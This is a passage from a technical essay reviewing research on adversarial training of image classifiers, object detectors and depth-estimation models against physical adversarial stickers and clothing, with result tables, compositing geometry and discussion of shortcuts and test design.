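The program also has to choose where to put the sticker. Wu and colleagues slid a plain grey rectangle across the image, found the position where it did the most harm, and optimised the rectangle's colours there. This search runs the model once for each position, and there are 676 positions for a 7-by-7-pixel rectangle in a 32-by-32 image of a sign and 24,025 for a 70-by-70 rectangle in a 224-by-224 photograph of a face. Their faster search tried only the positions with the largest gradients, 10 for signs and 30 for faces.

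Even that takes a lot of computation for a detector, because one photograph may contain many objects. PBCAT places a square at a random position on each object, divides it into 64 smaller squares, and keeps the 32 with the largest gradients. This takes only one pass through the model for the whole photograph.

### Whether the training stickers have to look real

An attacker who trains a sticker on unrealistic images may end up with one that fails in print. For a defender, the same lack of realism can be harmless. Let $S_{\text{print}}$ be the stickers an attacker could print and $S_{\text{sim}}$ the simulated stickers used in training. If every printed sticker has a simulated counterpart that is at least as harmful to the model, then

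$$\max_{s\in S_{\text{print}}}L\;\le\;\max_{s\in S_{\text{sim}}}L$$

Suppose a printed sticker in a dim room can only have brightness values between 0.15 and 0.55. Training that allows every value from 0 to 1 includes that range, along with many values that no camera would record there. A model that resists the worst simulated sticker therefore also resists the worst printed one.

The inequality has two practical weaknesses. The program finds a fairly strong sticker but never the worst one, and if its search favours bright, high-contrast patterns, it may never try the duller ones that a printer produces. A model also has limited capacity, so training it to resist impossible stickers may make it worse at its ordinary task.

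Wu and colleagues trained their classifiers with very unrealistic rectangles, without accounting for the shape of the object, the light or the printer, but they tested them on stickers of other shapes, including patterned glasses frames that covered 6.5% of each face photograph. Against strong versions of the glasses attack, training on rectangles worked far better than two other defences. Classifiers trained on small changes to the whole image got fewer than 40% of the faces right. Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common answer, got fewer than 20% right.

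The face classifier also resisted square stickers covering 20% of the image, although the rectangles used in its training had covered about 10%. Accuracy on clean images fell slightly. The sign classifier still recognised every stop sign without stickers, and its accuracy on all 16 types of sign fell from 98.7% to about 95%.

These tests were small and used only digital stickers. The face classifier had to distinguish only ten people, and the attack on stop signs used 40 images, so each image accounted for 2.5 percentage points of the result.

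Hingun and colleagues tested their adversarially trained detectors on the relit composites in their REAP benchmark. The stickers used in training were probably less realistic than these, because the detectors learned from a different set of street photographs, which lacked the sign outlines that REAP needs to place a sticker in perspective. The table shows the attack success rate against each detector before and after adversarial training.

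| Detector | Small sticker | Medium sticker | Large stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 39.2% → 5.1% | 56.1% → 23.5% | 82.0% → 53.6% |
| YOLOF | 38.9% → 12.7% | 52.8% → 34.7% | 86.1% → 64.3% |
| DINO | 28.0% → 0.1% | 38.4% → 0.1% | 83.5% → 4.3% |

The small sticker measured 10 by 10 inches and the medium one 10 by 20. The large attack used two medium stickers on one sign. Adversarial training nearly eliminated the threat small stickers posed to Faster R-CNN, but the large attack still succeeded more than half the time.

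Hingun and colleagues found the results surprising and checked whether their attack had been too weak. Each sticker in the table had to work on a whole class of signs. When the researchers made a separate small sticker for each sign, the success rate rose to 16.0% on Faster R-CNN, 28.2% on YOLOF and 2.7% on DINO. They conclude only tentatively that the detectors are robust, and call for more research.

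Another of their results supports that caution. Stickers made for the hardened YOLOF succeeded on 7.0% of signs against the hardened Faster R-CNN, compared with 5.1% for stickers made for Faster R-CNN itself. An attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one who has never seen it, so the search evidently missed some better stickers, and 5.1% is probably an underestimate.

It is unclear whether adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. Hingun and colleagues say in their conclusion that it lowered average precision on clean images by about 5 points. But in their results table for REAP, average precision without stickers rose from 72.9 to 73.3 on Faster R-CNN, from 54.8 to 55.0 on YOLOF and from 68.2 to 74.2 on DINO. The 5-point loss may come from another set of images, but they don't identify one in the conclusion.

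### Pasted patches against clothing

*PBCAT* reports tests against both adversarial patches, which cover part of an object, and adversarial clothing, which can cover most of a person. The detectors were trained on ordinary photographs of 80 kinds of object. The attacks on people used the square sticker from the 2019 work by Thys and colleagues and two kinds of clothing: AdvTexture, a repeating pattern that works from many angles, and AdvCaT, which resembles military camouflage.

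For the clothing tests, a differentiable renderer drew a dressed 3D person on photographed backgrounds. The program optimised the clothing on 376 backgrounds and tested it on 130 others. The attacker had full access to each defended detector.

The table gives Faster R-CNN's average precision on a scale of 0 to 100, where higher figures mean a better defence. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

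| Defence | Square sticker | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Best of ten defences without adversarial training | 64.4 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Training on faint whole-image noise | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Training on square patches | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Training on square patches and faint noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| PBCAT: selected parts of patches and faint noise | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

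The second row covers defences that try to find and hide a sticker or filter its effects inside the model. It shows the best score in each column, and no single defence achieved all three. Adversarial clothing defeated all of these defences. The strongest earlier defence against it was AdvOD, in the third row, which was not designed for physical attacks. PBCAT's published gain of 29.7 points is its lead over AdvOD on AdvTexture.

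Training on simple patches alone did not help. Against the square sticker, the detector trained this way scored slightly lower than the undefended one. But Wu and colleagues and Hingun and colleagues got good results with pasted patches, so success must depend on other details of the training.

Combining square patches with noise helped a great deal against stickers, but against clothing the combination scored lower than AdvOD's noise alone. The benefit came from selecting the most harmful parts of each patch. When the program selected half the parts at random, the scores were 59.0 against stickers, 14.2 against AdvTexture and 47.0 against AdvCaT.

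None of this made the training images more realistic. No printed sticker looks like a PBCAT patch, which is a scatter of small squares that change each colour by at most 64 steps, leaving the object partly visible. A printer also could not reproduce the faint noise, which changes each colour by at most 4 steps. These results suggest that training benefits more from changes that cover many places and exploit real weaknesses than from changes that look like stickers.

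The gains varied between detectors. On FCOS, which finds objects in a single stage, PBCAT scored 55.1 against AdvTexture but only 26.0 against AdvCaT. On the transformer-based DN-DETR, it scored 16.8 against AdvTexture and 56.8 against AdvCaT. A defence tested on one detector or garment may therefore not work as well on another.

The paper also gives two slightly different scores against AdvTexture, 60.2 in the main results and 63.3 in two of the ablations, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison with the other defences. On clean photographs of people, PBCAT lowered the score only from 96.2 to 95.4.

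### When geometry determines the right answer

The label "stop sign" is still correct if a program pastes the sign into a photograph at the wrong size. Realism matters more when the model has to measure something that the composite can distort, such as distance.

A depth model estimates how far away each part of a photograph is. A sticker on a car may make the model place the car much farther away than it is, which could mislead a driving system. In *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2023) trained two depth models, Monodepth2 and DepthHints, to resist such attacks by compositing a car into real road scenes. In *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, Cheng, Han and colleagues (2024) extended the tests.

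They treated the car as a flat board showing a photograph of its rear at true size. The board's centre is straight ahead of the camera at distance $z_c$, and the board is turned by an angle $\alpha$. A point $x_b$ metres to the side of the centre and $y_b$ metres below it has the position

$$x=x_b\cos\alpha,\qquad y=y_b,\qquad z=z_c+x_b\sin\alpha$$

In the image, it appears at

$$u=\frac{fx}{z},\qquad v=\frac{fy}{z}$$

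where $u$ and $v$ are measured in pixels from the centre of the image and $f$ is the focal length in pixels.

For example, a board 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, placed 9 metres from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, appears 200 pixels wide from straight behind. Turned by 30 degrees, it appears about 174 pixels wide, and its near edge is 175 pixels high while its far edge is 159. The program draws the car in that shape and takes the remaining pixels from the road photograph.

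It then composites the same car into a second photograph, taken at the same moment by a camera beside the first. The pair makes it possible to train the model without measured distances. For cameras a distance $b$ apart, an object at distance $z$ shifts between the two images by

$$d=\frac{fb}{z}$$

pixels. The cameras were 0.54 metres apart, so the car in the example shifts by $1000\times0.54/9=60$ pixels.

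If a sticker makes the model estimate the car's distance as 15 metres instead of 9, the estimate implies a shift of 36 pixels between the two photographs. When the program uses that shift to rebuild one photograph from the other, it takes the car's pixels from a place 24 pixels off. The rebuilt car doesn't match the original, and training adjusts the model to reduce the mismatch, so the composite's geometry in effect supplies the correct distance.

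Incorrect geometry therefore teaches the model a wrong distance. Cheng and colleagues tested this in 2024 by using half the true camera spacing when they drew the car in the second photograph. In the example, the car would shift by only 30 pixels, which corresponds to a distance of 18 metres. After training on such pairs, the model's depth map had blurred outlines around the car. The researchers show this in a picture but do not report how much the error grew.

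The attack used in training could change up to a tenth of the car's pixels by any amount, and those pixels didn't have to form a connected sticker. The table shows how far different attacks then shifted Monodepth2's estimate of the car's distance, averaged over distances of 5 to 30 metres. The sticker covered a tenth of the car.

| Training | Attack on scattered pixels | Attack with a sticker |
|---|---|---|
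| Original model | 6.08 m | 2.71 m |
| Paired photographs, strong scattered changes | 0.25 m | 0.39 m |
| Paired photographs, fainter changes to all pixels | 0.82 m | 0.40 m |
| Original model's estimates as labels, strong scattered changes | 0.94 m | 1.35 m |

Training with strong changes to scattered pixels and training with fainter changes to every pixel gave almost the same protection against the sticker. How the model learned the right distance mattered more, since training on the original model's own estimates left an error more than three times as large. The gain was smaller on DepthHints, where the sticker's effect fell from 0.70 to 0.46 metres. Monodepth2's average error on clean road scenes rose slightly, from 2.125 to 2.16 metres.

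In the 2024 tests, Cheng and colleagues also examined whether the composited car was necessary. They trained a model with the attack applied directly to the road photographs, without adding a car, and the scattered-pixel attack then shifted its estimate by 0.82 metres. Training without the car lowered the error by 5.26 metres, about 90% of the 5.83-metre reduction from full training. Including the car cut the remaining error by more than two thirds.

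Other kinds of realism made less difference. Training only on views from straight behind gave an error of 0.271 metres, against 0.251 with angles up to 30 degrees. Some composites showed the car on top of other objects, but removing those composites lowered the error only from 0.251 to 0.248 metres. The researchers used a flat board and left glare, reflections and exact shadows to future work.

The variety of objects used in training may matter more than these details. The model had trained on one black SUV. Scattered changes to a white saloon car shifted its estimate by 1.41 metres, and changes to a traffic barrier shifted it by 1.62 metres. These shifts were far smaller than the original model's 4.26 and 4.48 metres, but several times larger than the shift for the SUV.

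Cheng and colleagues also asked 100 people to rate the composites on a scale from 1 (a car projected at random) to 10 (a real scene). The average ratings were 7.7 for size, 7.21 for location, 7.43 for lighting and 7.74 overall. The published counts of ratings don't add up to 100 for any of the four questions, so readers can't check the averages. The ratings also measure what people notice, which may differ from what affects a depth model.

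### Shortcuts a model can learn

A hardened model can do well in tests because it has learned to recognise signs that a sticker was added digitally. *Cut, Paste and Learn*, the 2017 work on pasted objects, found that artificial edges made detectors worse. In adversarial training, a model might learn to ignore anything inside a perfectly sharp square border. It would then resist digital stickers with that border but might fail against printed ones, which have softer edges in photographs.

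The digital tests by Wu and colleagues cannot rule out that the model learned to detect the edges of the pasted square. PBCAT's results on clothing are harder to explain by this shortcut, because a full outfit doesn't have the edges of a small pasted square. To discourage the shortcut, a defender can vary the edges, as the 2017 researchers did, and add harmless patterns with the same edges, so that the border no longer indicates an attack.

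If every training sticker sits at the centre of an object's box, the detector can also use the sticker to find the centre without recognising the object. *PBCAT* describes this problem and addresses it by placing stickers at random around the centre. It also leaves half the objects without a sticker, so the detector must still find objects without one.

Even when a PBCAT patch is placed at random, a detector could infer the size of the object's box from it, because the patch's side is a fixed fraction of the box's diagonal, about 28% in the main experiments. A patch 40 pixels wide therefore implies a diagonal of about 141 pixels. Removing half the small squares makes the patch harder to measure, but varying its size independently of the box would be safer. A tester can check whether the detector uses this shortcut by pasting patches onto empty backgrounds and counting the boxes it draws.

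A shortcut of this kind might explain why the hardened DINO detector missed fewer road signs when they carried stickers designed to hide them. In the road-sign tests, it missed 9.4% of the signs without stickers, but only 1.8% with small stickers, 1.2% with medium ones and 3.6% with large ones. Hingun and colleagues suspect that the detector had overfitted to some of the training stickers. If those stickers always lay on signs, it may have learned to treat a sticker as evidence of a sign. Testing it on walls and lamp posts with stickers would show whether it had learned this.

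Detectors can also overfit to sticker size. On Faster R-CNN, adversarial training prevented 87% of successful attacks with small stickers, 58% with medium ones and 35% with large ones, so a test with small stickers can greatly overstate the protection against larger ones. The decline doesn't prove that the detector had adapted to one size, because larger stickers also hide more of the sign.

Training on larger stickers helps only up to a point. In a set of PBCAT experiments with 16 squares per patch instead of 64, increasing the patch's side from 28% to 42% of the box's diagonal raised the score against stickers from 78.3 to 80.4. Increasing it to 57% lowered that score to 63.4, and the score against AdvTexture fell from 50.8 with the smallest patch to 24.6. On a square object, the largest patch covers 64% of the area before the program discards half of the patch. The researchers suspect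 that patches this large destroy too much information about the object for the detector to learn from it.

Distance also matters because it changes a sticker's size in the image. Cheng and colleagues got the best results when they trained at distances of 5 to 10 metres, even though they tested at up to 30. The stickers varied too little in size when every car was at 5 metres, and many were too small to be useful in training when cars were placed up to 30 metres away.

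### Tests on photographs and printed stickers

Most of these results come from digital tests. Both *PBCAT* and Cheng and colleagues argue that digital tests are sufficient because printing and changing conditions usually weaken an attack, so a model that withstands the digital version should withstand the printed one more easily.

That is reasonable for averages but doesn't hold for every view, as Yuan and Zhang's flat overlays showed. So a hardened model could pass a digital test and still fail against the printed sticker in some views.

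Cheng and colleagues attached a printed sticker to the back of a real car and filmed it on the road. The sticker left a hole in the car in the original model's depth map, but not in the hardened model's. They published pictures and a video but no error figures for this test.

The physical evidence for PBCAT is four videos of people wearing adversarial clothing indoors and outdoors, supplied by the teams that designed the clothes. Ordinary Faster R-CNN often missed the people, while the hardened version found them in most frames. The paper again gives no detection rates. The clothing already existed, so presumably nobody had designed it to fool the hardened detector. An attacker who knew about the defence could design a new pattern against it, as was done in the digital tests.

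Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, measured the effect of adversarial training on real photographs, although they changed the lighting instead of adding stickers. They used a differentiable renderer to find lighting that made a classifier err. They then trained one set of classifiers on ordinary photographs alone, a second with 100 added renderings under random lighting, and a third with 100 under adversarial lighting.

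For the test, they took 500 photographs of oranges in a laboratory while a projector cast different patterns of light on the fruit. Average accuracy was 4.6% after ordinary training, 40.4% after training with random light and 65.8% after training with adversarial light. All three kinds of classifier scored about 77% on ordinary test images. The renderer was simple, with matt surfaces and no light bouncing between objects, yet training on its images improved accuracy on real photographs.

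Random light accounted for 35.8 points of the gain, and the adversarial search added another 25.4. Part of the benefit of adversarial training may therefore come from more varied images, so a defender should compare it with training on random variation. The test covered one kind of object in one laboratory, and Liu and colleagues call the experiments preliminary.

None of these studies trained the same model once on crude pastes and once on realistic composites, then tested both versions on printed stickers. A fair comparison would use the same photographs, sticker sizes and number of strengthening steps for both versions, then test each with new stickers made to attack it, using matched photographs.

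If printed stickers fooled one model in 10% of views and the other in 5%, such a test would need about 430 independent photographs per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Four videos of a few people or one drive with a stickered car can reveal a complete failure, but not a difference of that size.
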